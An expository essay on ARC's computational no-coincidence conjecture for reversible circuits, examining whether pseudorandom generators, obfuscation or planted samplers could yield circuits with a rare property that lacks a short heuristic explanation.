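# Can cryptography produce circuits with striking properties but no short explanation?

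## What is a short explanation of a circuit, and why might cryptography rule one out?

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open claim in theoretical computer science. It states that whenever a circuit behaves in a way far too unlikely to be an accident, a short text can help a checking program find something in the circuit that accounts for the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, published the conjecture in a 2025 post, *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture builds on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

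ARC cares about this conjecture because it wants to explain neural networks. A trained network does its task far better than a network with random weights, which is very surprising for a large computation, and ARC wants to account for this from the network's internal structure. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in this sense and change its research direction. Circuits are a simpler place to test the idea because "surprising" can be defined exactly for them. Cryptography uses circuits to hide structure, so anyone who wants to refute the conjecture will look to cryptography first.

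### Reversible circuits and property P

A circuit is a network of wires and gates. Each wire carries a bit, 0 or 1, and each gate takes in a few bits and outputs a few bits. Most familiar gates lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and different inputs always give different outputs, so no information is lost. The standard example is the Toffoli gate, which leaves two bits unchanged and flips a third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. A reversible circuit is built only from reversible gates. It never sends two inputs to the same output, so it permutes (shuffles) its possible inputs.

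ARC builds a random circuit with 3n wires and n² layers of gates. Each layer randomly divides the wires into n groups of three and applies to each group a gate chosen uniformly at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. For n = 100, the circuit has 300 wires and a million gates. ARC thinks these details probably matter little, as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs well.

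We call an input a hit if the input and its output both end in n zeros. A circuit has property P if it has no hits.

In the smallest case, n = 1, the circuit is a single gate on three bits. Four of the eight inputs end in 0, and P requires all four to go to the four outputs that end in 1. There are 4! ways to arrange those inputs and 4! ways to arrange the rest, so 576 of the 40,320 possible gates have P, or one in 70. P is therefore uncommon at n = 1, but not striking. It gets rare very quickly as n grows, yet some large circuits have it for simple reasons. For example, a circuit with a NOT gate on every wire and nothing else has P because it turns every input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in ones.

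The conjecture is about telling such circuits from random ones. It states that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that reads a reversible circuit C on 3n bits together with an advice string π and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of what it reads), such that:

- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
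- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

The same verifier must work for all circuits, but the advice can depend on the circuit. A verifier could trivially meet the first requirement alone by accepting everything, or the second alone by rejecting everything. The advice has to exist, but it need not be possible to find it by examining C.

V can't succeed here by ignoring the advice and trying some inputs, though that approach refuted an earlier version of the conjecture for ordinary circuits. In a random circuit, only about one relevant input in 2^n is a hit, so at n = 100 a tester would need about 10^30 trials to expect to see one. After any feasible number of trials, a random circuit and a circuit with P look the same.

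The 99% figure is a convenience. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, applies it only to random circuits that lack P, which changes almost nothing because so few have P. The post then shows that, under an extra assumption about how problems translate into one another, the conjecture implies the same statement for any percentage below 100%, though with a slower verifier. An ARC researcher replied that the stronger statement seemed plausible to him, but he did not see why the extra assumption should hold.

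### An explanation is allowed to be wrong

The second requirement allows V to accept up to 1% of random circuits, and any number of carefully constructed ones, even if they lack P. An explanation in ARC's sense, unlike a proof, therefore doesn't guarantee that the circuit has P.

A proof is advice that establishes P with certainty. One always exists, since somebody could in principle run the circuit on all 2^(2n) relevant inputs and list the results. At n = 100, the list would have 2^200 lines. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (DeDeo, 2024) describes the same situation in number theory. Suppose some thousand-digit even number were not the sum of two primes. Checking every smaller prime would prove it, and any undergraduate could write the program, but the proof would be a hopelessly long and unsatisfying reason for the fact.

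A heuristic explanation is advice that shows structure making P unsurprising, with no guarantee that P holds. ARC (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, defines "heuristic" as a quantitative approximation that need not have a rigorous justification. The model case is to treat two things as independent until someone points out a connection. In the circuit of NOT gates, if we know nothing about the wiring and treat the outputs as independent random strings, the absence of hits seems extremely unlikely. Once we learn that the last wire passes through one NOT gate and touches nothing else, we expect P to hold.

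In that example the remark amounts to a proof, but ARC gives another in which it does not. The circuit leaves the first n wires alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern, so whether it has P depends only on the scrambled part. There are 2^n settings of those 2n wires that end in n zeros, and each is a hit with probability 2^(−n), so we expect one hit. P holds if there are no hits, which has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%. By assumption, nothing else visible distinguishes the circuits that have P from those that don't, yet V must accept every one that has it. So V has to accept "this circuit leaves its first n wires alone" as a sufficient explanation, and it will also accept a great many circuits for which P is false. The remark is still a good explanation, because it raises the chance of P from extremely small to better than one in three.

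Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, restate the conjecture with the same allowance for false positives. They also propose a version for random neural networks, but are agnostic about whether it is true. They write of explanations that "prove" the property, but these explanations can be mistaken, so they are not proofs in the usual sense. The distinction matters because replacing 99% with 100% would turn the conjecture into the statement NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

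DeDeo offers a case against separating reasons from proofs. On standard unproved assumptions, a great many true statements have no efficient proof, and he considers whether some of them might still have good reasons. He finds this possibility awkward because mathematicians use their sense of what has a reason to decide what to try to prove next, and a lemma they believe but cannot prove is of little use to them. Because choosing what to prove this way works so well, he suspects that good reasons and short proofs mostly go together. This seems right about mathematicians, but it has less force against ARC, which wants to know how often a computation misbehaves and needs only a well-founded estimate.

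The formal conjecture also does not fully capture the idea that inspired it. ARC concedes that some verifier might satisfy both requirements with advice strings that cannot naturally be read as descriptions of structure.

### How rare is property P?

Suppose that, instead of a random circuit, one had a truly random permutation of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of an output that does too. The expected number of hits is therefore 2^(2n) × 2^(−n) = 2^n. If the outputs are roughly independent, the chance of no hits is

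(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

(The outputs of a permutation cannot repeat, so they are not quite independent, but this changes the exponent by only about 1.) At n = 10, the probability is already e^(−1,024), or about one in 10^445.

The figure is certainly wrong for real random circuits, because they are not truly random permutations. ARC's recipe can produce a layer of NOT gates followed by layers of gates that do nothing, and that circuit has P. A draw from the recipe uses roughly n³ log n random bits, so the chance of drawing this circuit is at least e^(−c·n³·log n) for some constant c. For large n that is tiny, but still far larger than e^(−2^n).

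How much can one say without pretending that the circuit is a random permutation? A modest amount of randomness goes a surprisingly long way. Suppose only that any two different inputs go to a uniformly random pair of different outputs, a condition called pairwise independence. The expected number of hits is still 2^n. The variance, which measures the typical squared distance from that mean, is below 2^n, because a hit at one input makes a hit at another very slightly less likely. Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of straying from the mean by a distance d or more is at most the variance divided by d². To have no hits at all is to stray by 2^n, so

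Pr[P] ≤ 2^n / (2^n)² = 2^(−n).

Random reversible circuits do come close to this condition. In *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, Gay, He, Kocurek and colleagues (2025) proved that random circuits of three-bit gates, in fixed layouts where gates join only neighbouring wires, are approximately k-wise independent, meaning that their outputs on any k inputs are jointly distributed almost as a random permutation's would be. The variance adds up the errors over some 2^(4n) pairs of inputs, so the error per pair must be very small. An error of ε = 2^(−3n) keeps the bound at roughly 2 × 2^(−n). *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) shows that the number of random gates needed for k-wise independence on n wires grows like n·k·log(1/ε), up to smaller factors. For pairs, at this ε, that is about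 n² gates, and ARC's circuits have n³. The wiring in ARC's circuits differs slightly from the wiring in these theorems, so applying them would take a little more work, but the margin is wide.

Dunbar and Aaronson also rely on the work of Gay and colleagues for the claim that P is rare. A bound near 2^(−n) is more than enough for the 99% clause. At n = 100, this bound means that the random circuits V may wrongly accept can outnumber those with P by a factor of more than 10^27.

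### Do any circuits have P by pure luck?

The first requirement covers every circuit with P, including any that has P by sheer luck. Such a circuit would have no structure for the advice to describe. The proved bound is much too weak to settle whether any exist. One can estimate how many there are by multiplying the number of ARC's circuits by the chance that a random permutation has P. This estimate is itself a heuristic argument, because it treats each circuit as if it were a fresh random permutation.

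In one layer, there are (3n)!/(6^n · n!) ways to sort the wires into groups of three and 40,320^n ways to choose the gates. The count for all the layers is the product of these two numbers raised to the power n². These counts are so large that only their natural logarithms are readable.

| n | log of the number of circuits | 2^n | log of the expected number with P by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14,768 | 1,024 | 13,744 |
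| 15 | 52,519 | 32,768 | 19,751 |
| 16 | 64,258 | 65,536 | −1,278 |
| 17 | 77,661 | 131,072 | −53,411 |
| 20 | 129,020 | 1,048,576 | −919,556 |

The expected number of lucky circuits is about e^(19,751) at n = 15 but e^(−1,278), effectively zero, at n = 16, and it falls rapidly after that. The change is abrupt because the log of the number of circuits grows only a little faster than n³, while 2^n doubles each time n increases by 1. Different circuits can compute the same permutation (two NOT gates in neighbouring layers may cancel, for instance). Correcting for that example lowers the log of the number of circuits at n = 15 to about 45,500, which doesn't move the cut-off.

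So flukes exist, in huge numbers, but only for small n. They do no harm to the conjecture, which is a statement about what happens as circuits grow. For n up to 15 a verifier can simply try all the relevant inputs, of which there are at most 2^30, about a billion. That is a fixed cost, and a fixed cost never spoils a polynomial running time. (The 99% clause needs the same reading. At n = 1, one circuit in 70 has P, which is already more than 1%.)

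ARC's first requirement also covers circuits with far more than n² layers. These are more numerous, and some can satisfy P by chance, but only when they are so large that the verifier can check P by brute force. With G gates there are at most e^(G·L) circuits, where L is the log of the number of choices for a single gate and its position, about 26 at n = 100. A circuit that satisfies P by chance becomes a real possibility only once G·L reaches about 2^n. At that size, checking all 2^(2n) relevant inputs takes around 2^(2n) × G steps. This is at most about L² × G³, a polynomial in the size of the circuit, so the verifier needs no advice.

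A lucky circuit could still exist at some large n. The expected number of such circuits is extremely small but not zero, and no known argument rules them out. ARC therefore expects that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so nobody could prove it from them. But if the count is even roughly right, circuits that have P for a reason someone has hidden are a bigger concern than lucky ones.

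### The tools for hiding things

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs, meaning that every polynomial-time algorithm fails to invert it except with negligible probability. Multiplication of large primes is a familiar candidate. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that online encryption depends on the difficulty of finding a large number's prime factors, although anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

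A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that efficient tests cannot tell from random. For example, a generator that turns 256 random bits into a million can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. Each output is therefore very unusual, and its 256-bit seed describes it completely, but without the seed it looks random to efficient tests.

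Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, does something similar to whole programs. It is a randomised way of rewriting a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits have equal size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell which one was rewritten. For example, one circuit might compute (a + b)(a − b) and another a² − b². If the smaller is padded to the size of the larger, obfuscating either one hides which formula its designer used. ARC describes iO more strongly, as a way to rewrite any algorithm so that no polynomial-time observer learns anything from the code beyond its input-output behaviour. That description is a helpful picture, but the formal guarantee is narrower. It covers only whether the two rewritten circuits can be told apart, and does not ensure that every fact about a single circuit is hidden.

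A trapdoor is secret information that makes an otherwise infeasible task easy. For example, someone who multiplies two primes to make a 600-digit number knows the primes and can use them to decrypt messages encrypted with the number, while everyone else sees only the number.

The program that picked those primes is a sampler, an efficient randomised algorithm that outputs objects. The random bits it used are its coins. Anyone with the program and a record of its coins can run it again and get the same primes. Obfuscators and the training runs that produce neural networks also use coins.

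The assumptions behind these tools are unproved. One-way functions and pseudorandom generators could not exist if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose answers are quick to check were also quick to solve. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is confident that the two differ but sees no good approach to a proof. Even a proof that they differ would not show that the tools exist, because cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances, not just the worst ones. Most cryptographers still believe that the tools exist.

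*Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) shows that reversible gates can carry out the Luby–Rackoff construction, a standard recipe for ciphers. If one-way functions exist, the result is a reversible circuit with a short secret key, and no efficient test of its inputs and outputs can distinguish it from a random permutation. So a highly structured circuit can appear to behave like one with no structure. Obfuscation also hides the structure of the wiring, and ARC accepts that if someone could obfuscate a neural network's weights like this, standard analysis of the network would be hopeless in the worst case. The worry for the conjecture is that someone could build a circuit to have property P and then use these tools to remove every visible trace of how they did it. For the conjecture to hold, the verifier would still need a short piece of advice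 that distinguishes this circuit from nearly all random ones.

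## Can a pseudorandom generator give a circuit a rare property that nobody can prove?

The answer is probably yes, because under plausible but unproved assumptions, a pseudorandom generator yields circuits that almost certainly have property P even though no short proof of this exists. These circuits don't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because the advice only has to point out the feature that makes P likely, which is easy to do.

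### Putting an ordinary function inside a reversible circuit

Let F be any function that turns 2n bits into n bits. Split the 3n wires into three groups of n, called x, y and z, and let the circuit compute

(x, y, z) → (x, y, z XOR F(x, y)).

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the map twice restores z, so the map is a permutation even if F loses information. To look for hits, we set z to all zeros. The output then ends in F(x, y), so the circuit has P exactly when F never outputs all zeros.

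ARC considered stating the conjecture for ordinary circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output all zeros. It dropped that version because random ordinary circuits do not behave like random functions. The map above converts the old examples to the reversible setting.

ARC uses a special case of the map to show that P is hard to decide in the worst case. This case turns an ordinary circuit D, which reads n bits and outputs one, into a reversible circuit that leaves z alone when D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z when D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, the output ends in zeros when D(x) = 1, which violates P, and in ones when D(x) = 0. So P holds if and only if D never outputs 1, meaning D is unsatisfiable.

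In a footnote, ARC writes "satisfiable" here, but the word should be "unsatisfiable". For example, if D outputs 1 on every input, then D is satisfiable, the reversible circuit does nothing, and every relevant input is a hit.

The slip doesn't affect ARC's main claim, that deciding P is coNP-hard, because the corrected statement supports it. A statement is of coNP type if, whenever it is false, a short counterexample refutes it. "D is unsatisfiable" is the standard example of the hardest statements of this type. P is also of this type, because a single hit refutes it.

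### The candidate

Now choose F so that it almost certainly avoids all zeros. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches n/2 bits to n. Draw a random n-bit string s once, wire it permanently into the circuit, and set

F(x, y) = G(first n/2 bits of x) XOR s.

The output does not depend on the rest of x or on any of y. F outputs all zeros only if G outputs s, so P fails only if s is in G's image, the set of strings that G can produce. G has 2^(n/2) seeds and there are 2^n strings, so a random s is in the image with probability at most 2^(−n/2).

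At n = 100, G has about 10^15 seeds and there are about 10^30 possible strings, so P fails with a probability below one in 10^15. (A 50-bit seed is too short for real security. At a microsecond per seed, a thousand processors would try them all in two weeks. A cryptographer would take n = 512 or more, but n = 100 keeps the arithmetic readable.)

The circuit can be very small. Oded Goldreich proposed a generator in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025) describes a much-studied version that computes r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄r₅ modulo 2. A fixed list specifies which five seed bits to use for each output bit. Adding this value to one of the z wires takes three gates that each flip the wire if a seed bit is 1, and one Toffoli gate for the product. For 100 output bits, this takes 400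 gates, plus a NOT gate wherever s has a 1, for a total of about 450, compared with a million in ARC's random circuits at this size.

### Computing without spare wires

Most generators need somewhere to write intermediate results. An ordinary circuit uses spare wires for this, but here all 3n wires already carry input bits. Michael Ben-Or and Richard Cleve found a way to borrow a wire that holds unknown data and return it unchanged. Suppose a target wire t should flip when f and g are both 1, and some other wire w holds an unknown bit:

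1. Flip t if w and g are both 1.
2. Flip w if f is 1.
3. Flip t if w and g are both 1.
4. Flip w if f is 1.

Steps 1 and 3 together change t by wg + (w + f)g, which equals fg modulo 2, and step 4 restores w. The procedure computes f and g twice each. If f and g are built from smaller parts, a version of the procedure can compute them too, so each level of depth multiplies the gate count by about four. A function of depth d therefore needs about 4^d gates, which is polynomial in n if d is at most a constant multiple of log n.

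Generators this shallow exist under standard assumptions. Besides Goldreich's generator, Ren and colleagues discuss one based on learning parity with noise, the assumption that noisy linear equations modulo 2 are hard to solve. Each output bit is a sum of small products, so the generator has logarithmic depth.

For deeper functions, a designer can pad the circuit with more wires. P concerns only inputs whose last third is all zeros, so the extra wires in that third start at zero and can serve as workspace. The circuit computes F in that workspace, copies the answer to n of the wires, and then runs the computation backwards to clear the rest. Padding also works for ARC's reduction when D is too deep for the borrowing trick.

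### Why a proof may be missing

For the candidate circuit, P means that G(r) differs from s for every seed r. A single seed with G(r) = s would refute this, but the only obvious proof is to check every seed. At n = 100, that proof has 2^50 lines, compared with 2^200 for a general circuit, but its length is still exponential in n.

An efficient test also cannot distinguish good choices of s from bad ones. A dishonest designer could pick a seed r, set s = G(r), and hand over a circuit for which P is false. An efficient test that could distinguish such an s from a random one would break the generator.

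This does not yet show that no short proof exists. Ordinary security is about algorithms that work alone, whereas a proof checker gets a hint that someone with unlimited time may have found. The difference matters for one textbook generator. Let f be a one-way function that permutes 50-bit strings, and let b(r) be a bit that is easy to compute from r but hard to guess from f(r). The generator outputs the 50 bits b(r), b(f(r)), b(f(f(r))) and so on, followed by the result of applying f to r 50 times.

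Because f is a permutation, only one seed could have produced the second half of a 100-bit string s. If s is outside the generator's image, that seed proves it. The checker applies f to the seed 50 times, confirms that the second half matches, and looks for a mismatch in the first half. A mismatch means that no seed produces s. Finding the right seed requires inverting f, but a 50-bit proof still exists for every s outside the image, so with this generator the candidate isn't even unprovable.

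In *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, Tzameret and Zhang (2023) prove a related general result. They define a "super-core", which plays the role of b against adversaries who receive hints, and show that nearly one-to-one functions cannot have one.

The candidate therefore needs a stronger kind of generator. Steven Rudich defined one in 1997 and called its outputs demi-bits. G is a demi-bits generator if no small checker, even with hints, can accept a noticeable fraction of all strings while rejecting every output of G. Only certificates that a string is *not* an output count as a break, because the seed can always serve as a hint proving that a string is an output. If G meets this definition, then in any given proof system a random s has, with overwhelming probability, no short proof that it lies outside the image of G, which is the property the candidate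 needs.

Nobody has proved that demi-bits generators exist. If they do, NP differs from coNP, and so P differs from NP. There is some indirect evidence that they exist. Tzameret and Zhang recount a theorem of Ján Pich that derives their existence from a stronger form of the common belief that small circuits are hard to learn from examples.

They also show that a generator that adds one bit to an n-bit seed can be stretched to add n^c bits, for any c below 1. This is less than doubling the seed's length, but it is enough for the candidate. If G adds k bits to its seed, a random s lies in G's image with probability at most 2^(−k), which is negligible when k = n^c.

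### Strings that no proof can exclude

Demi-bits allow a few strings to have short proofs that they are outside the generator's image. Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be, has a stricter notion that allows none. A proof system here is any efficient checker that accepts at least one proof of every tautology (a formula that is true for every setting of its variables) and no proof of anything else. Krajíček (2012), in *On the computational complexity of finding hard tautologies*, explains how to express "s is outside the image of G" as a tautology of polynomial length. G is a proof complexity generator for a proof system if none of these tautologies has a short proof in that system.

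Alexander Razborov conjectured that a certain construction, applied to any function that is hard enough on average, gives such generators for Extended Frege, which is roughly textbook propositional logic that also allows abbreviations. Krajíček considers extending this conjecture to every proof system. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) reports that researchers have confirmed cases of Razborov's conjecture only for restricted systems much weaker than Extended Frege.

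In *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators*, Krajíček (2022) studies a bolder conjecture, that a single generator is hard for all proof systems. Equivalently, some efficient function that adds one bit to its input has an image that intersects every infinite NP set (a set whose members all have short certificates of membership). One direction of the equivalence is easy, because if an infinite NP set did not intersect the image, its certificates would serve as short proofs that its members lie outside the image.

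An attack on ARC's conjecture could use a different generator to defeat each proof system, because the verifier V is one fixed algorithm and a designer may choose the generator after seeing V. Ren and colleagues show that such generators exist if there are demi-bits generators with enough stretch.

Rahul Ilango independently found another derivation, which Ren and colleagues describe in an appendix. It looks very much like the candidate. It starts with a demi-bits generator G with n-bit outputs and fixes 30n "shift" strings u₁, …, u₃₀ₙ. The new generator outputs G(r) XOR uᵢ, where the seed consists of r and i. Here a string is hard if it has no short proof of lying outside G's image. Hard strings are common, so for well-chosen shifts every n-bit string equals a hard string XOR one of the shifts.

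Suppose that some s had a short proof of lying outside the new image. For a suitable i, the string s XOR uᵢ is hard, yet the same proof would show that it lies outside G's image, which is a contradiction. So no s has a short proof. (The proof system must be able to carry out the simple step from s to s XOR uᵢ.) Li and colleagues get the same effect without shifts. They keep only a random subset of G's output bits, and with constant probability the result is a proof complexity generator.

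These conjectures must be about families of strings, because for any single string s, someone could design a proof system that takes "s is outside the image" as an axiom.

### Pointing to the bottleneck

So there may well be circuits that have P with no short proof that they do. But they still have an explanation, because everything that F does passes through n/2 bits, and that bottleneck is enough to make P unsurprising.

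At n = 100, the advice can list the 150 wires that the circuit never uses (the second half of x and all of y) in fewer than 1,500 bits. The verifier checks that no gate reads or changes a listed wire. The last 100 bits of the output can then depend on only 50 of the 200 free input bits, so they take at most 2^50 values on the relevant inputs. If we have no reason to think that G and s are related, each value has a 2^(−100) chance of being all zeros, so the total chance of failure is about 2^(−50).

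This again uses the presumption of independence, the default of treating apparently unrelated things as independent (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*). Without the advice, we would treat the 2^200 outputs as independent and conclude that P is extremely unlikely. The advice shows that they are copies of just 2^50 outputs, so we instead presume that those 2^50 outputs are independent of s.

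ARC's example from the previous section, a circuit that leaves n wires alone, works the same way. That circuit has 100 idle wires and the candidate has 150. In general, if b of the first 2n wires are idle, the relevant inputs fall into 2^(2n−b) groups, and either all the inputs in a group are hits or none are. On average 2^(n−b) groups are hits, so the chance that no group is a hit is about e^(−2^(n−b)).

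| Circuit at n = 100 | Idle wires | Separate groups of inputs | Average number of groups that are hits | Chance of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly random permutation | 0 | 2^200 | 2^100 | e^(−2^100) |
| ARC's untouched wires | 100 | 2^100 | 1 | about 37% |
| Generator circuit | 150 | 2^50 | 2^(−50) | all but 1 in 10^15 |

Ninety idle wires would not be nearly enough, since the chance of P would then be e^(−1,024).

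The average number of individual hits is 2^100 in all three rows. In the generator circuit, almost every choice of s gives no hits, but a rare bad choice gives at least 2^150. The Chebyshev bound of the previous section therefore does not apply to this circuit, because it requires any two inputs to behave almost independently.

Christiano and colleagues do a similar calculation for SHA-256, a widely used hash function with 256-bit outputs. They ask whether any 256-bit input gives all zeros. There are 2^256 inputs, each with a 2^(−256) chance of doing so, so the probability that none does is about 1/e, the same as for ARC's untouched wires. They add that any argument that changed this estimate by even 2^(−128) would be a major development in cryptanalysis. The estimate for the generator circuit could also change. It makes P nearly certain, but finding a seed r with G(r) = s would prove that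 P fails.

Ilango's version is not much better as a counterexample. At n = 100 it uses 3,000 shifts, which widens the bottleneck from 50 bits to 62, so a random s lies in the image with probability below one in 10^11. No s has a short proof, but the explanation is almost as good as before.

More generally, a generator's output is by definition longer than its seed. This makes a random s likely to fall outside the generator's image, and it also creates a bottleneck that the advice can point to. A designer can eliminate the proof by choosing a better generator, but that generator will still have the bottleneck.

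Circuit complexity has a long-standing example of this problem. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that almost every function from k bits to one bit needs a circuit of about 2^k/k gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. Yet Li and colleagues note that, as of September 2026, the best lower bound for any explicit function was only slightly above 3k. Suppose a generator's seed describes a small circuit and its output is the full table of that circuit's values. Then "s is outside the image" means that no small circuit computes the table s. Shannon's count, which is the bottleneck argument again, gives excellent reason to believe this for a random s, but it doesn't prove it for any particular s.

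### The verifier may accept bad circuits too

A dishonest designer who sets s = G(r) can submit the same advice, and the verifier will accept the circuit even though P is false for it. The conjecture allows this because almost no random circuits have idle wires.

Of the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits, only 4! = 24, or one in 1,680, leave a given wire idle, neither reading nor changing it. In ARC's random circuits at n = 100, each wire passes through 10,000 gates, and the chance that even one of the 300 wires stays idle throughout is below 10^(−32,000). The verifier can therefore accept every generator circuit, good or bad, and stay far below its 1% allowance.

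That allowance is large enough that a much simpler verifier could also handle the candidate by accepting any circuit with an idle wire. An idle wire is a poor explanation, since it only raises the chance of P from e^(−2^100) to e^(−2^99), but this verifier would still meet both requirements. ARC concedes something similar when it says that its conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. A more serious candidate must have no idle wires or visible bottleneck, for instance because the circuit is obfuscated, and the verifier would then need advice that recovers what the designer hid.

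## Why does the record of how a circuit was built defeat most planted counterexamples?

A designer runs a program to plant property P in a circuit, and the program's random choices can serve as the advice. The verifier runs the program again with the same choices and checks that it produces the same circuit. This works however thoroughly the program disguised the circuit, because the verifier doesn't have to find the hidden structure.

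As a simple example, suppose a sampler D follows ARC's recipe for random circuits with one change. Gates may read the last wire but not alter it, except for one gate in the middle layer that always flips it. The circuit therefore flips the last bit of every input, so an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in 1, and P holds.

D then disguises its work. It picks a small block of gates at random, replaces it with another block of the same size that computes the same thing, and repeats this many times. The aim is a circuit in which nothing about the last wire looks special. (A few test runs would still give this design away, since the last bit flips every time. A better design would hide that too, but the argument below applies equally to good and bad designs.)

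### Running the sampler again

D's coins determine every choice of wiring, gate and replacement. The verifier V_D reads a circuit C and the advice, runs D with the advice as its coins, and accepts if the result is C, gate for gate.

For every circuit that D can output, the coins that produced it serve as advice that makes V_D accept. D runs in polynomial time, so it uses only polynomially many coins, and running it again is feasible. V_D also accepts very few random circuits, because it accepts only outputs of D, all of which have P. At n = 100, the bound from the first section puts the share of random circuits with P at around one in 10^30.

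This second step relies on P being rare. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, thinks P is very likely rare, and says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if it weren't, since P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. The version of the conjecture in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* counts only random circuits that lack P. V_D accepts none of those, so P's rarity doesn't matter for that version.

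V_D shows that D's outputs alone cannot refute the conjecture. To refute it, a critic has to show that every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits also misses some circuit with P, and V_D misses none of the circuits that D produces. V_D does not prove the conjecture, because it rejects every circuit with P that D cannot produce. But anyone with a verifier for other circuits can combine it with V_D and accept whenever either one accepts. The combination accepts hardly any more random circuits than the original verifier.

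Recovering the coins from the finished circuit may be impossible in practice, because D can behave like a one-way function from coins to circuits. That doesn't make the circuit a counterexample, since the conjecture requires only that the advice exist. One can still question whether the coins count as an explanation.

The same obstacle arises in the study of pseudorandom generators. Tzameret and Zhang note that a cryptographic generator, under the usual definition, is never secure against an adversary who guesses the seed. Such an adversary accepts a string if some seed produces it, so it accepts every output of the generator and almost no random strings. Rudich defined demi-bits to exclude this attack. The no-coincidence conjecture allows it, because the verifier has to accept the planted circuits and reject the random ones, and guessing the seed does both.

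### From one sampler to all of them

A critic may choose the sampler after seeing the verifier, so a separate verifier for each sampler is not enough. But a single verifier can handle a very large class of samplers if the advice also includes the sampler's program and a proof that the program works.

Suppose there is a proof, from the standard axioms of mathematics, that every output of D has P. In the example above, the proof is short: the permitted gates don't change the last wire's value, one gate flips it, and each replacement preserves what the circuit computes. The advice for a circuit C then has three parts: D's program, the proof about D, and the coins. The verifier checks the proof line by line, runs the program on the coins, and compares the result with C.

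Together, these parts form an ordinary proof that C has P, because every output of D has P and C is an output of D. The verifier is a proof checker, so it never accepts a circuit that lacks P. A single proof about D covers circuits of all sizes, so its length stays fixed as n grows, and for large circuits nearly all of the advice is coins.

If a designer can guarantee that every circuit a sampler outputs has P, then the coins used to build each circuit are a short proof of P for that circuit. The generator circuit in the previous section is an exception. Its sampler fails whenever the random string s lands in the generator's image, so its coins do not establish P.

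If D never fails but nobody can prove it, the general proof checker cannot use D, but V_D still works. The conjecture requires only that a suitable verifier exist, and V_D is suitable if D is correct, whether or not anyone knows that it is.

### Can anyone prove a counterexample?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where ARC also posted the conjecture, made a similar argument after saying that the subject was outside their expertise. They reasoned that a counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits with P for which the length of the advice grows faster than any polynomial. Proving the counterexample would require showing that every circuit in the family has P. But that proof would have a finite length, and with minor changes it could serve as the advice for any of the circuits. The commenter concluded that nobody could ever prove a counterexample.

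Eric Neyman, also of ARC, answered that this covers only constructive proofs. Someone might instead show, without giving an example, that for every verifier there is some circuit with P that the verifier fails to accept.

Neyman's answer seems right, and the weak point in the commenter's argument is the "minor changes". To apply a proof about a whole family to one particular circuit, the advice must also show that the circuit belongs to the family. When the family comes from an efficient sampler, the sampler's coins show this, but other families have no comparable evidence of membership.

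For example, given a verifier V, let Cₙ be the first circuit on 3n wires, in some fixed ordering, that has P and that V rejects on all advice up to a certain length. If such a circuit exists, the proof that it has P takes one line, because P is part of the definition. But that line doesn't help V as advice, because to confirm that a given circuit is Cₙ, V would first have to check that it has P, which is what the advice was supposed to establish. V would also have to check that no earlier circuit meets the definition.

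So the commenter's conclusion holds for families whose members a verifier can recognise given a short hint. These include any family produced by an efficient sampler with a proof of correctness, and hence most constructions a cryptographer would naturally try.

### Descriptions eight bits shorter

Another general verifier checks only the length of the description, not whether the sampler is correct. Hilton points out that the conjecture has no built-in proof system. The verifier only has to use the advice to separate circuits that might have P from random ones, and any unusually short description lets it do this.

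ARC's recipe chooses uniformly from N circuits. At n = 100, the formula in the first section gives log₂ N ≈ 27.9 million, so writing down a typical random circuit takes about 27.9 million bits. The verifier uses a fixed decoder, a polynomial-time program that turns descriptions into circuits. A description can consist of a sampler's program followed by its coins, so one decoder can handle many samplers. The verifier accepts a circuit C if the advice decodes to C and is at least 8 bits shorter than log₂ N.

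Only a few circuits can have such descriptions, because there are not enough short strings to go round. Let m be the greatest length allowed, so that m ≤ log₂ N − 8. There are 2^m strings of length m, half as many of length m − 1, and so on. The total number of strings is

2^m + 2^(m−1) + … + 1 < 2^(m+1) ≤ N/128.

Each string decodes to at most one circuit, so the verifier accepts less than 1/128 (about 0.78%) of random circuits. With a margin of 7 bits, the same count would only give a bound of 1/64 (about 1.6%), which is over the limit.

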